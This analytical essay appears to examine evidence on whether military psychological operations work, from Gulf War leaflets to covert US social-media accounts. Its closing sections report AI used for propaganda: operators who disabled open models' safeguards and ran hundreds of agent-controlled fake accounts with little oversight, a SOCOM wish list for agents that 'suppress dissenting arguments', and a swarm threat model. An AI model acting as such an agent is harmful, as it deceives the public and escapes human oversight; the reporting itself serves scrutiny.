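| Share of prisoners who... | Leaflets | Radio | Loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
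| Came across the messages | 98% | 58% | 34% |
| Believed them | 88% | 46% | 18% |
| Said the messages influenced their surrender or desertion | 70% | 34% | 16% |

These figures grew as others repeated them. Jeffrey Jones, who had commanded a PSYOP battalion in the war, and Jack Summe wrote in a 1997 essay, reproduced in Psywarrior's *Gulf War Facts on the Effectiveness of PSYOP*, that 98% of prisoners had seen the leaflets and done what they urged. They also wrote that 80% of radio listeners, and more than half of those who heard loudspeakers, followed the instructions. In Hosmer's figures, 46 of every 58 radio listeners (79%) *believed* the broadcasts, and 18 of 34 (53%) believed the loudspeakers. Somebody seems to have reported the figures for belief as figures for obedience.

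*PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom*, an article for soldiers, makes the bolder claim that PSYOP messages "persuaded" about 44% of the Iraqi army to desert and more than 87,000 men to surrender. This attributes all the desertions and surrenders to the messages.

Even the original survey can't show that leaflets caused surrenders, because the interviewers spoke only to prisoners. In a force of 10,000 soldiers, 9,800 could have seen a leaflet that had no effect on them. If half the men then surrendered because they were hungry, whether or not they had seen a leaflet, the prisoners would include about 4,900 who had seen one and 100 who hadn't. Interviewers would find that 98% of the prisoners had seen a leaflet. To judge whether the leaflets worked, they would also need to know the share among the 5,000 men who didn't surrender, which in this example is also 98%.

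The sample was also skewed, because most prisoners came from front-line infantry divisions, where leaflets fell most thickly and men had the least chance of retreating. The 70% who reported an influence were at least answering a question about cause, but they were guessing at their own motives and had good reason to give their captors an agreeable answer.

The coalition had bombed these men for 38 days before the ground attack. Air strikes on supply trucks left many front-line units short of food and water, and prisoners of all ranks named the air campaign as a key reason for their low morale. The coalition also planned the bombing and the leaflets together. It warned each of six infantry divisions by leaflet and radio that B-52 bombers would strike the next day, bombed them, and then dropped more leaflets pointing out that it had kept its word. A U.S. Air Force history argues that such strikes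 made later threats believable.

That is probably good practice, but it makes the two effects impossible to separate. Warning only three of the six divisions, chosen at random, would have avoided the problem, though a commander trying to save lives would understandably refuse.

The deserters' destinations also cast doubt on how much the leaflets mattered. As many as 160,000 Iraqis may have gone home before the ground war, while only several thousand crossed into Saudi Arabia. When coalition appeals to desert named a destination, it was the Saudi side, so most of the men who left went somewhere no leaflet had suggested. *The Perfect Enemy* (Mueller 1995) argued that the Iraqis had little intention of fighting and that their will was largely broken before the first bomb fell, which would mean that even the bombing gets too much credit.

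The strongest evidence that the messages worked comes from Faylaka, an island off Kuwait that coalition forces had cut off. A PSYOP team circled it in a helicopter, escorted by gunships, and told the garrison by loudspeaker to form up at the radio tower the next day and surrender. The next day, 1,405 Iraqis, including a general, were waiting there. The broadcast clearly organised the surrender, since the men gathered where and when it had told them to. It may not have created the wish to surrender, because an isolated garrison might have given up to the first marines ashore, but it made a landing unnecessary.

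Both camps can quote an Iraqi brigadier general captured by British forces, who ranked the leaflets second only to the bombing as a threat to his troops' morale.

### "I Want to Live"

Ukraine has run "I Want to Live", a surrender service for Russian soldiers, since September 2022. Soldiers or their relatives contact it through a hotline or a chatbot, and Ukrainian staff arrange a way across the front line. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldiers Surrender to Ukrainian Forces in Kupiansk* describes one case in which an infantryman wrote to the chatbot and Ukrainian troops then took him and two others prisoner.

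Applications leave a far better trail than leaflets do, because staff can match a surrender to an earlier message from the same person. After six months the project had received 9,836 applications, according to Ukrinform's *I Want to Live project for Russians ready to surrender*. At one year, more than 200 soldiers had surrendered and another 1,072 people were waiting for safe passage, according to Ukrinform's *Over 200 Russian soldiers surrender to Ukraine*. When the project was nearly three years old, it had received more than 47,000 applications and just over 400 people had surrendered through it, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Russian Soldiers Can Surrender and Actually Survive*. That is fewer than one surrender for every hundred applications, though many applications come from relatives, and some may come from curious people or Russian intelligence.

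The surrenders were also a small share of all Russian prisoners. *On average 60 to 90 Russian servicemen surrender every week* (ArmyInform, 2025) reports December 2025 totals from the government's Coordination Headquarters for the Treatment of Prisoners of War, which also supplied Ukrinform's figures. Ukraine had by then captured more than 10,000 Russians, so the 400 are about 4%. The weekly number of prisoners reached 350 in August 2024, the month Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region. The headquarters lists Kursk among the places where Ukraine took the most prisoners, and an offensive that overruns thinly held positions is a much more likely cause of the jump than improvements to the surrender website.

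All of these numbers come from Ukrainian officials through state outlets. Ukraine has an interest in telling Russian soldiers that many of their comrades have surrendered safely, so the statistics also serve as a message to them. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent. At the two-year mark, project staff said in Ukrinform's *Over 40,000 Russians contact ‘I Want to Live’ project over two years* that they were bringing soldiers across every two days on average. At that pace, the total would have grown by more than 300 between the first and third anniversaries, but the published totals grew by only about 200.

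Outsiders can't easily check the figure of 400, because Ukraine records these men as captured in battle so that their families keep their payments and avoid persecution. The figure is modest enough that it doesn't look inflated. But even if it is exact, it counts people who used the line, some of whom would have found another way to surrender.

### Which stage was scarce

If operators had lacked content, more leaflets should have gone with more surrenders. Hosmer compared seven weeks' worth of leaflets in three wars:

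| War | Leaflets in seven weeks | Surrenders and defections |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | about 670 million | Few from regular communist units |
| Korea | nearly 90 million | Mass surrenders in 1950 and 1951, few afterwards |
| Gulf | about 29 million | About 87,000 prisoners |

The gap is even wider per soldier. The coalition dropped roughly 100 leaflets for every Iraqi in the area, compared with more than 2,500 for every communist soldier in the field in Vietnam. But leaflets that land in a forest may reach nobody, and Viet Cong officers had their men collect and burn them. The Iraqis were in open desert, in positions that pilots could find. Better delivery may therefore explain some of the difference.

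Korea is a better test because it allows a comparison of the same armies in the same war. North Korean units collapsed in the autumn of 1950 and Chinese units in the spring of 1951. Most of the war's two billion leaflets fell in its second half, when very few soldiers surrendered. Hosmer explains the collapses by sustained attack, hunger, and a ground offensive that arrived before the enemy could recover. He found all three together in Kuwait and in the two Korean collapses, but not in Vietnam or the later stalemate in Korea. He compared only five periods, and his sponsor, the Air Force, had an interest in his conclusion. Whether or not his theory is right, surrenders did not rise with the number of leaflets.

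In the German case, surrenders were limited by how often a soldier's squad broke up and gave him an opening, which leaflet writers could prepare for but not create. In Vietnam, the limit was usually the lack of an offer that people could trust and safely accept. In the November 1964 campaign, for example, the messages worked but the reception of people who responded failed. In the Gulf, bombing made the threats credible and leaflets reached nearly everyone, but the campaign had almost stalled earlier because the PSYOP plan was awaiting a signature. ARSOF History, which covers the US Army's special operations forces, describes a "near-crippling delay" in approving it. Permission doesn't fit neatly into production, targeting or evaluation, but it may have been the tightest limit in that war.

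Ukraine struggles to reach Russian soldiers, and someone then has to bring each man who surrenders through the front line. Russia's censors had blocked 256 of the project's web domains by its first anniversary, and newly mobilised soldiers often have no phone or internet access. More messages might bring in more applications, but the project already had tens of thousands.

Some evidence points the other way. Herz compared his position to that of a car maker advertising in newspapers that print 25 times as much material about its cars exploding. By that comparison, Allied propagandists produced far too little material. But his remedy was to repeat one simple theme that soldiers could believe, because he could never match the German state's output.

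The hardest document for a sceptic to dismiss is a Viet Cong headquarters' assessment from April 1971, which Koch quotes. The headquarters had no reason to flatter the Americans, yet it judged the enemy's propaganda, Chieu Hoi and intelligence work "very successful" and blamed it for serious losses. It reported that half the local guerrillas in some districts had defected, and that many of its men were reading the leaflets and keeping them. A headquarters explaining its losses may prefer to blame enemy propaganda over its own leadership, but this is still better evidence than a prisoner's answer to his captors. The assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the leaflets, because it groups them with intelligence work. It also says that most of the village officials who had deserted their posts or defected were attracted by "the secure life" in government-held areas.

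## Afghanistan, Iraq and online messaging, where results could not be shown

In Afghanistan and Iraq, American forces mostly wanted people to accept foreign troops, trust a new government and turn against insurgents. These outcomes are harder to count than prisoners. In Afghanistan, the forces promoted these goals by leaflet, radio, billboard and conversation for most of a decade before the Marine Corps asked RAND how well the effort had worked.

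### Nine themes in Afghanistan

Arturo Munoz had poor records to work from when he wrote RAND's *U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan* (2012). Nobody kept a central file of which messages units had sent or how people had responded, regional commands worked in different ways, and the military was increasingly classifying its PSYOP activity. Units had not systematically tested their products on audiences after releasing them.

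Munoz therefore graded nine recurring themes by judgement. He asked whether Afghans would find the message and the messenger believable, whether the message suited their culture, politics and religion, and whether any evidence suggested that it had influenced them as intended. His sources included military briefings, opinion polls, press reports, and interviews with American officers, Pashtun tribal leaders and former Taliban. He called the grades tentative and wrote that observers usually can't tie a change in behaviour to a particular message.

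| Theme | Munoz's rating, 2001–2010 |
|---|---|
| The war on terror justifies the US intervention | Ineffective |
| Rewards for the capture of al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders | Ineffective |
| Coalition forces bring peace and progress | Effective to 2005, then mixed |
| US forces have overwhelming technology | Effective to 2005, then mixed |
| Democracy benefits Afghanistan, so vote | Effective to 2005, then mixed |
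| Al-Qaeda and the Taliban are enemies of the Afghan people | Mixed |
| Rewards for handing in weapons | Mixed |
| Local people should help to eliminate roadside bombs | Mixed |
| The Afghan government and its forces bring peace and progress | Mixed |

American forces first tried to justify the invasion of Afghanistan with posters, leaflets and videos of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A reporter in the village of Tadokhiel saw patients at an army clinic watch one of the videos. Most had never seen a television and could not make sense of the planes, towers and rubble. But an infantry captain who took part in similar screenings wrote that nothing interested villagers more, and that support for US forces grew. Munoz quotes both accounts and suggests that different villages may have reacted differently, though the captain was also judging his own side's work from personal observation.

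The reward for Osama bin Laden reached $25 million, but Munoz found no significant lead that came from it. He gives several reasons. People living on two dollars a day or less could not picture such a sum. The leaflets gave the amount in dollars, though most people on the border used Pakistani rupees, and did not explain how informants would be kept safe. Most local coalition officials had no instructions for dealing with anyone who came forward. Probably nobody who picked up a leaflet knew where bin Laden was.

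This is the clearest result in the study, because tips about bin Laden can be counted and there were no useful ones. Failure was easier to document than success because a count of zero needs no baseline or comparison group.

The offer of money for weapons shows why counts above zero are hard to interpret. In April 2010 the military announced that its rewards programme in eastern Afghanistan had brought in more than 560 tips in three months, of which 99 led to weapons caches and 18 to the capture of important insurgents. The announcement gave no figures for an earlier period. Munoz had seen nothing comparable from other regions, so he left the rating at "mixed". He also suspected that most people who handed in individual weapons were tribesmen who needed cash, which would mean the programme was paying the wrong audience.

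The campaign against roadside bombs was a real case similar to the hypothetical telephone line described earlier. Villagers in some places volunteered information, while others were too afraid of the Taliban. Munoz thought this fear mattered more than the credibility of the messages. He reproduces one staff's plan as a model, including its audience analysis and impact indicators, but he found no data on how the audience reacted and so could not show whether the plan had worked.

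Three themes slipped from "effective" to "mixed" around 2006, and Munoz attributed the decline mainly to events. Afghans had grown disillusioned with a corrupt government that could not protect them, and they resented night raids and air strikes. In one national poll, 77% called air strikes by US and NATO forces unacceptable. Events may also explain the themes' earlier success. Many Afghans were glad to see the Taliban go in 2001, so a leaflet promising peace and progress would have looked effective even if nobody had read it.

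Polls in Afghanistan could not isolate the effect of messaging on opinion. The most prominent one surveyed about 1,500 people across the country, but the most important audience was rural Pashtuns in the south and east. Another surveyed 552 men in Helmand and Kandahar and found more pessimism. Neither was designed to test particular leaflets or broadcasts. Some officers ran their own local surveys. One of them conducted more than 200 interviews in uniform and body armour, with armed men nearby. He warned that the answers he got might be unreliable, and quoted a Pashto saying that one "no" is worth a thousand "yeses".

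Munoz's account of the missing measures of effectiveness drew on a 2006 study by Joseph Cox, an Army major. Cox found that doctrine gave little guidance on assessing messages and did not provide for returning to an audience days or weeks later. Staff stored their messages on one computer system and intelligence about the population on another, and they had too few analysts to combine the two. Some officers told Munoz that the Army had since fixed much of this, but others said the criticism still held. Munoz recommended testing messages on local focus groups and polling by district before and after campaigns.

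RAND titled its 2012 press release *U.S. Military's Efforts to Influence Afghan Population Have Grown Less Effective*, but nobody had measured that trend. The judgement is plausible, though it comes from an informed observer comparing his impressions of two periods.

Three years later, *Information Operations* (Munoz and Dick, 2015) reported some tactical successes in Afghanistan but little progress on measures of effectiveness since 2010. It urged the Pentagon to carry out the 2012 recommendations.

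### What the money bought in Iraq

Pentagon spending on information operations rose from $9 million in 2005 to $580 million in 2009, according to USA Today figures quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon psychological operations fall flat*. It later fell to $202 million as troops left Iraq. (The Pentagon's definition of the term also takes in electronic warfare and attacks on computer networks, so the share that went on messages is unclear.)

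Iraq attracted most of the early scrutiny. In 2008 the journalists Karen DeYoung and Walter Pincus reported that four private firms would receive up to $300 million over three years for publicity there. According to MountainRunner's *Inspector General's report on Information Operations Contracts* (2009), Congress responded by asking for an investigation, and the head of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to look at the contracts.

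The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Information Operations Contracts in Iraq* (2009) lists 172 contracts and orders worth $270.1 million from the 2006 to 2008 financial years. The smallest was for $450, and six task orders made up 69% of the value. The money paid for television commercials, documentaries, billboards, text messages and novelty items, as well as polls and focus groups. The auditors could not establish how much the Pentagon had formally committed under every contract, because finance units in Iraq handled many smaller payments that were not recorded in the central database.

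On 26 September 2008, four days before the end of the financial year, officials placed 23 of the listed orders, worth about $17.5 million. Some may have been routine renewals, but placing so many at once suggests that the timing depended more on a budget deadline than on what staff had learned about their audience.

The auditors' first report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Information Operations Contracts in Iraq* (2009), examined how officials had written and awarded the largest contracts. The auditors found that officials had followed the rules in awarding them, but that the work order mixed PSYOP with public affairs without specifying the audience for each, even though the military is allowed to aim PSYOP only at foreigners. They found no evidence that anyone had aimed it at Americans, but concluded that the contracts may not have met the military's needs.

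In January 2010 the inspector general also concluded that PSYOP in Iraq had worked. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2015) later summarised the evidence. The military headquarters in Iraq had gathered statistics on Iraqi perceptions in five categories, now redacted, and saw a positive trend. Generals told the auditors that the messages had a big impact on the turnaround in Iraq, and the headquarters' communications director said that they had contributed to the fall in violence.

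That is weak evidence for such a confident conclusion, because the organisation that ran the messaging also supplied the statistics, and the summary mentions no comparison group. Iraqi opinion might well have improved without the messaging, since in 2007 the United States sent about 30,000 more troops and many Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was more sceptical in an unpublished report obtained by USA Today. Vanden Brook (2013), in *Report raps military propaganda efforts as ineffective*, wrote that the Pentagon was running such operations in 22 countries and had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them since 2005. The headline calls the programmes ineffective, but according to the article, the GAO found that their impact was unclear and that the military did not know whether it was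 reaching the right foreign audiences.

### The contractor that made and assessed the messages

In August 2009 the Army hired Leonie Industries both to produce messages for Afghanistan and to assess them. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Contract and Controls Over Information Operations Assessments in Afghanistan Should Be Strengthened* (2013) criticised the contract for not clearly separating the people who made the messages from the people who judged them, and for setting no measurable standards for the work.

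The military had a testing and evaluation detachment that looked for trends in monthly surveys and intelligence reports. But Leonie sent the government a monthly invoice listing the products it had made, and a government representative checked that the products had arrived and that the amount was right. He also had to confirm that the work was satisfactory. The contract had no measurable standards, so the auditors thought his ability to judge this objectively was limited.

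The task force in charge replied that the contractor was not assessing its own work, but agreed to tighten its procedures to remove that impression. It rewrote its rules on who did what and put measurable standards into the next contract, which it expected to award by December 2013. It declined to add them to the existing contract, partly because of Leonie's "successful past performance". The Army office that had awarded the contract did not comment on the draft report.

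The auditors documented a risk of bias but did not show that Leonie had produced a biased assessment. Still, the task force vouched for the company's past performance under a contract that had no measurable standard for performance.

In January 2014, Special Operations Command was preparing to hire an independent contractor to test whether its messages persuaded their audiences, according to Roll Call's *Do Military Propaganda Efforts Work?* (2014), which quotes USA Today. The plan followed years of ad hoc reviews.

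### WebOps

The most serious allegations about assessment concern WebOps, Central Command's online campaign against Islamic State. About 120 people worked on it in Tampa, Florida, many of them Arabic specialists employed by contractors. They looked for potential recruits on social media and tried to dissuade them from joining, often under invented identities.

Desmond Butler and Richard Lardner of the Associated Press published an investigation of the programme in January 2017. Current and former workers told them about colleagues with poor Arabic who wrote "Palestinian salad" when they meant "Palestinian authority". A scoring team employed by the contractor, Colsa, read the exchanges and judged whether each person was becoming less extreme. Three former members of that team said a manager had encouraged them to record progress even when they saw none. Four current or former workers said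 they had seen people manipulate the data.

Central Command declined to answer the reporters' questions about the programme. The workers' accounts support one another, but they are still allegations, and some of the sources may have had grievances against their employer.

Honest scoring could also have misled Central Command. Staff presumably chose people because they had posted something extreme. Someone who has just written his angriest post of the month will probably write a milder one next, whether or not an American replies, and a scorer who compared the two would record progress. To rule this out, the team would have needed to identify suitable people, randomly choose some to leave alone, and score both groups the same way.

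The DoD Office of Inspector General later examined the military's messaging against Islamic State. Its *Evaluation of Combined Joint Task Force-Operation Inherent Resolve's Military Information Support Operations* found, among other things, that Central Command had made no plans to hand the work over to the State Department. Central Command said it could not plan the handover until the State Department asked for support. This dispute is about who should run the messaging and does not show whether it worked.

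The name "WebOps" stayed in use after the Tampa operation ended. The Intercept's *New Report Reveals Dirty Secret of Army Psychological Operations* describes national and regional WebOps centres that run pro-American websites and social media accounts. These are officially overt, but they often disclose the Pentagon's role only in the fine print.

### Unheard Voice

Other American accounts hid their origin altogether. In the summer of 2022 Twitter and Meta removed accounts for deceptive behaviour and gave some of the data to the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. *Unheard Voice*, the report the two groups published that August, described a series of covert campaigns lasting almost five years, in which fake people and fake news outlets promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia.

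The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two accounts with the most followers in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the US military.

The researchers did not say who was responsible. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumed countries of origin, and in November 2022 Meta reported links to people associated with the US military. By then the Washington Post had reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, had ordered a review of clandestine online operations.

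Major Kara Masick, who had assessed such operations, objected to the conclusions people drew from these figures. In her essay for the Information Professionals Association, she argued that the researchers had a limited, apparently non-random sample and had not seen the classified side of the campaigns. She also argued that likes and followers are a poor guide to influence. As with the State Department's Arabic posts, silent readers may have been persuaded, and may keep quiet because they think their opinion is unpopular.

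Her objection is strong when applied to likes, because an Iranian who agrees with an American message has good reason not to like it publicly. It is weaker for follower counts, which give some indication of how many people saw the posts. An account with a few hundred followers can still reach strangers through hashtags and replies, but it starts with a small audience. Silence is also as consistent with failure as with success, so the objection gives the operators no evidence that their messages worked.

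The Intercept made the mistake that Masick was worried about. It reported that the covert accounts had far less *effect* on foreign populations than openly American sources did, when the researchers had compared followers and engagement. Open accounts might also attract more followers for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as being older or better publicized.

Masick suggests that operators plant a distinctive phrase or image in their messages so that analysts can follow it as it spreads. Researchers relied on the same idea to track the invented story about Cartier jewellery. Masick also wants a separate unit to do the assessing, admitting that as an operator she had "prioritized looking better over getting better". Her suggestions would improve the evidence, but analysts still couldn't tell what a message changed by tracing where it went.

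### Vaccines in the Philippines

In June 2024 Chris Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake accounts, starting in the spring of 2020, to turn Filipinos against Chinese medical aid, including the Sinovac vaccine. The campaign could have led to deaths. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions given by former US military officials. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it played on fears that Chinese vaccines contained pork products. According to Reuters, it ended in mid-2021.

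A senior defence official confirmed to Reuters that the military had disparaged China's vaccine in developing countries. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the military uses social media to counter hostile influence, and pointed out that China had falsely blamed the United States for spreading Covid-19. The following month, Reuters reported that the Pentagon had admitted "missteps" to the Philippine government and told it that oversight had improved.

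It is unknown whether the campaign put anyone off a vaccine. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million, but doses were scarce and Filipinos had lost faith in vaccines before the pandemic. After a scare over a dengue vaccine, the share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018, according to a study by Heidi Larson and colleagues. The campaign's few hundred accounts may have lowered confidence further, but the vaccination rate can't show by how much. Critics who blame the campaign for deaths need evidence that it changed people's behavior, as does a commander who credits leaflets with surrenders.

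According to Reuters, the military's own review faulted the contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the Pentagon awarded the same company a $493 million contract for more work of this kind.

### The same gap, year after year

The inspector general's 2015 summary covered six reports issued between 2006 and 2013. They contained 13 recommendations, mainly about contracts, staffing, planning and responsibilities, and the inspector general had closed all of them by 2015. The recommendation that came closest to addressing effect was to include measurable standards in Leonie's contract. A command could follow all 13 and still not know whether its audience had changed.

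In 2019 the GAO found that the Pentagon had made limited progress on its 2016 information operations strategy. A July 2021 workshop on measuring the effects of information, written up by the research firm NSI (2021), concluded that the government still needed to develop measures of effectiveness designed for the purpose, even though military doctrine had called for such measures for years.

Staff shortages probably contribute. In March 2024 the inspector general reported that the Army's four PSYOP groups were at 60% of their authorised strength, according to The Intercept. A third of the Army Reserve's PSYOP detachments existed only on paper. Meanwhile, the head of Special Operations Command told Congress that operations aimed at strategic competitors had more than tripled in three years. A staffing report can't establish that Army PSYOP is "ineffective", as The Intercept's article calls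 it, but this one does suggest that few people were free to go back and ask an audience what had changed.

The military could list products, orders and invoices, and its commanders often said the messages had worked. But in the public record of these programmes, nobody set aside a comparable audience that did not receive the messages. The radio station in Garmser came closest, because hills happened to keep its signal from reaching some people.

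## The view that content production is the constraint

One explanation for this record is that the campaigns were too small and too slow to have much effect. An operator who wants to reach villagers in Helmand or young people in Manila needs writers who sound local, artists who know what a local poster looks like, and someone ready to respond when a rumour breaks. Without them, even a sensible plan slowly produces a few clumsy posts, like those of the WebOps workers who wrote "Palestinian salad".

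The Army's PSYOP groups were in fact well under strength, and Sandboxx, a military news site, reported that reservists were covering work that needed full-time staff. Russia dealt with the same problem by hiring. Its Internet Research Agency, the company behind many fake American accounts in the 2016 US election, had a team of 400 producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

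Delays also reduce readership, and a reply that takes three days may reach nobody even if it is well written. Doppelgänger's items lost relevance within a day, and a chain of officers must approve an American PSYOP series before its release.

A language model seems to fix all of this at once, since it writes in many languages at any hour and costs very little. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees much of the military's PSYOP work, has asked for roughly that. In August 2025 Biddle reported on a list of technology SOCOM hoped to buy within five to seven years. One item was a system of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that would play different roles "to increase the scale of influence operations". SOCOM's reason was that the online world "moves too fast" for its staff to engage an audience adequately. It wanted software that could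 read what people were posting, answer in line with the campaign's objectives, "suppress dissenting arguments", and write source material for its own side to cite. It also wanted to collect information on people who tried to discredit its messages, so it could send them tailored messages.

A SOCOM spokesman told Biddle that Pentagon rules require human oversight of such systems and that the operations do not target Americans. William Marcellino of RAND defended the idea, arguing that China and Russia already run AI-enabled campaigns and that countering them probably takes AI working at the same scale. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, disagreed. He said that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider", and worried that planners working on a country they barely understood would get AI output that matched what they already believed.

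The document is a wish list, so it is evidence only of what SOCOM thinks it lacks. SOCOM also wanted simulated societies on which planners could test campaigns, which suggests that it didn't think a shortage of writers was its only problem.

### What a post costs

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser of Georgetown University made the first serious attempt to estimate the cost of writing content for influence operations. He compared paying people to write short social media posts with having a language model draft them for people to check. His figures are now out of date, but the structure of the calculation has held up well.

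He took a wage range of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. Workers there wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour. He assumed that a person could prompt a model and review its draft two to ten times as fast as they could write a post from scratch, and that the model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents a post. He then drew 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges.

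The break-even point is easy to see. If a worker can review five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, AI saves money as long as more than one draft in five is usable. Averaged over Musser's ranges, and with the model's own cost included, the threshold came out at about one in four. Here is what a single usable post costs at the averages of his ranges, if three drafts in four are good enough:

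| How the operator makes the post | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A person writes it | 44 cents |
| A model drafts it and a person reviews it | 13 cents |
| The same, if the model were free | 12 cents |
| A model posts it with no human check | 1 cent |

The saving is about 31 cents per reviewed post, or 70%. Over a campaign of 10 million posts, that comes to roughly $3 million, though Musser's uncertainty range ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

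AI prices have since fallen sharply. If the price of a given level of performance fell tenfold every year, Musser's one cent would become a thousandth of a cent after three years. But the third row of the table shows that an operator who keeps the reviewer would save little, because nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. The large saving comes when models are good enough that the operator can stop checking their output.

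A saving of $3 million on 10 million posts is also small. Musser estimates that only three countries had more than 10 million tweets in the sets of removed accounts that Twitter published between 2018 and 2021, and that Russia had about 5 million, though he thinks these figures are a large undercount. The Pentagon's 2024 contract with General Dynamics IT was worth $493 million. At American wages the saving would be much larger, perhaps $30 million if staff cost ten times as much, but still a small part of that contract.

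Musser noted that his estimate covered only the cost of writing, and that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than writing their content. He also left out gains in quality, which he thought might be considerable because awkward idioms and copied text have often exposed foreign operators.

Another of his results has held up well. He asked whether AI companies could deter propagandists by monitoring for misuse and closing accounts. If the propagandists' only alternative is human writers, a company that catches 4% of outputs would deter them completely. But if they can download a free model that is nearly as good, they will switch to it, and even perfect monitoring will add little to their costs. The operators who made news in 2026 had switched to such a model.

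### A site that switched

Musser's paper is a model with assumed inputs. The best direct evidence of what AI does to a working propaganda outlet comes from DCWeekly.org, a fake American news site with invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of the Russian operation that spread the story about Zelenskyy's yachts.

Until 20 September 2023, the site mostly copied articles word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit, an American far-right site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, replacing the outlet's name with its own. After that, new articles used the facts and pictures from a source story, often from Fox News, but reworded the text. The operators carelessly left the AI model's notes in a few articles, including one that described the text as taking a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

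Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used that date as a natural experiment. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the site before and after the switch. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated AI's effect, so they used the busier period before the drop as the baseline. Daily output rose to 2.4 times that baseline.

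They also reported that the site covered a broader range of subjects. They sorted the text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, which is zero when an article is entirely about one topic and rises as it spreads over several. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45. The increase is weaker evidence of breadth than it looks, because entropy measures how mixed each article is. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The change of sources is more convincing evidence, since the site could now translate stories from Russian state media and give mainstream American reporting the slant it wanted.

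The researchers then tested whether the faster articles were worse. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period at random and showed them to American adults, 880 of whom counted in the final analysis. Each reader rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible the site seemed. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the level among people who had not read them. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was within the range of chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. (How well AI text persuades in general is a separate question with its own experiments.)

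This result supports the production view, because the operators published far more articles with no visible loss of quality. But a before-and-after comparison of one site has no control group, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time. Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch, which gave news sites more to publish. The researchers adjusted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine when measuring the site's increased focus on guns and crime, but not when measuring the rise in volume.

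The site's old method also fits poorly with the theory that content production is the constraint. DCWeekly had been pasting in other people's articles, which takes very little effort, so it was not short of text. AI gave it text that had the slant it wanted and that nobcould trace with a search engine. That may well be valuable, but it improves quality and disguise more than quantity.

The researchers think most of the articles were there to make the site look real, so that the dozen or so invented stories it was meant to spread would seem to come from a newspaper. Once the site is convincing, publishing 2.4 times as many articles may add nothing. The study has no figures on how many people read any of the site's content. Still, after the BBC exposed the site, similar ones soon appeared under the names of other American cities, and inexpensive filler articles must have made the sites easier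 to replace.

### Accounts that run themselves

DCWeekly's operators used AI only to make articles, whereas agents ran the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described in the New York Times. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of their story, reports that operators linked to Iran, China and two Israeli companies downloaded Chinese open models, in most cases switched off the safeguards, and deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. Because the models ran on the operators' own machines, no AI company could cut them off.

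The fake accounts in the Iranian campaign posed as ordinary Americans, posted memes hostile to the Republican Party, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) almost certainly describes the same network, which Meta removed and which had 35 accounts and about 79,400 followers. Meta judged its reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited". The operators also wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose joint projects, but nobody accepted.

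The two accounts differ on how much of the work AI did. US officials told the Times that AI agents ran the campaigns from start to finish, whereas Axios reported that human operators used AI for some of the content. Meta wrote in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August 2026, that it had not yet seen hostile actors use agents extensively at scale. Officials have intelligence that Meta lacks, and Meta has data from its own servers, so it is hard to say whose account is closer to the truth.

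*State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) reports that IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, according to its co-founder. He said that only about 1,000 worked and that their comments were not very successful at boosting engagement. He described the project as defensive research and denied running influence campaigns. The agents posted both for and against Israel's prime minister in the run-up to an election, which is consistent with a test but also with an attempt to stir up an argument.

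If his figures are right, nine in ten accounts failed before they could persuade anyone. A thousand working accounts achieved little, while 35 Iranian accounts gained nearly 80,000 followers. This suggests that the number of accounts and posts was not what held operators back.

### Swarms, observed and predicted

Some researchers think these crude efforts are an early version of something much more capable. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm by five properties. The table compares each property with what the 2026 reports describe.

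| Property of a swarm | Reported so far |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Iranian accounts kept up American personas; no public detail on memory |
| Common goal, with varied tone and content | Officials say agents coordinated the messaging |
| Adapts in real time to how people respond | AI comments that fit the post they answer; no account of agents learning from readers |
| Little human oversight | Officials say agents handled every stage |
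| Works across platforms | Four platforms |

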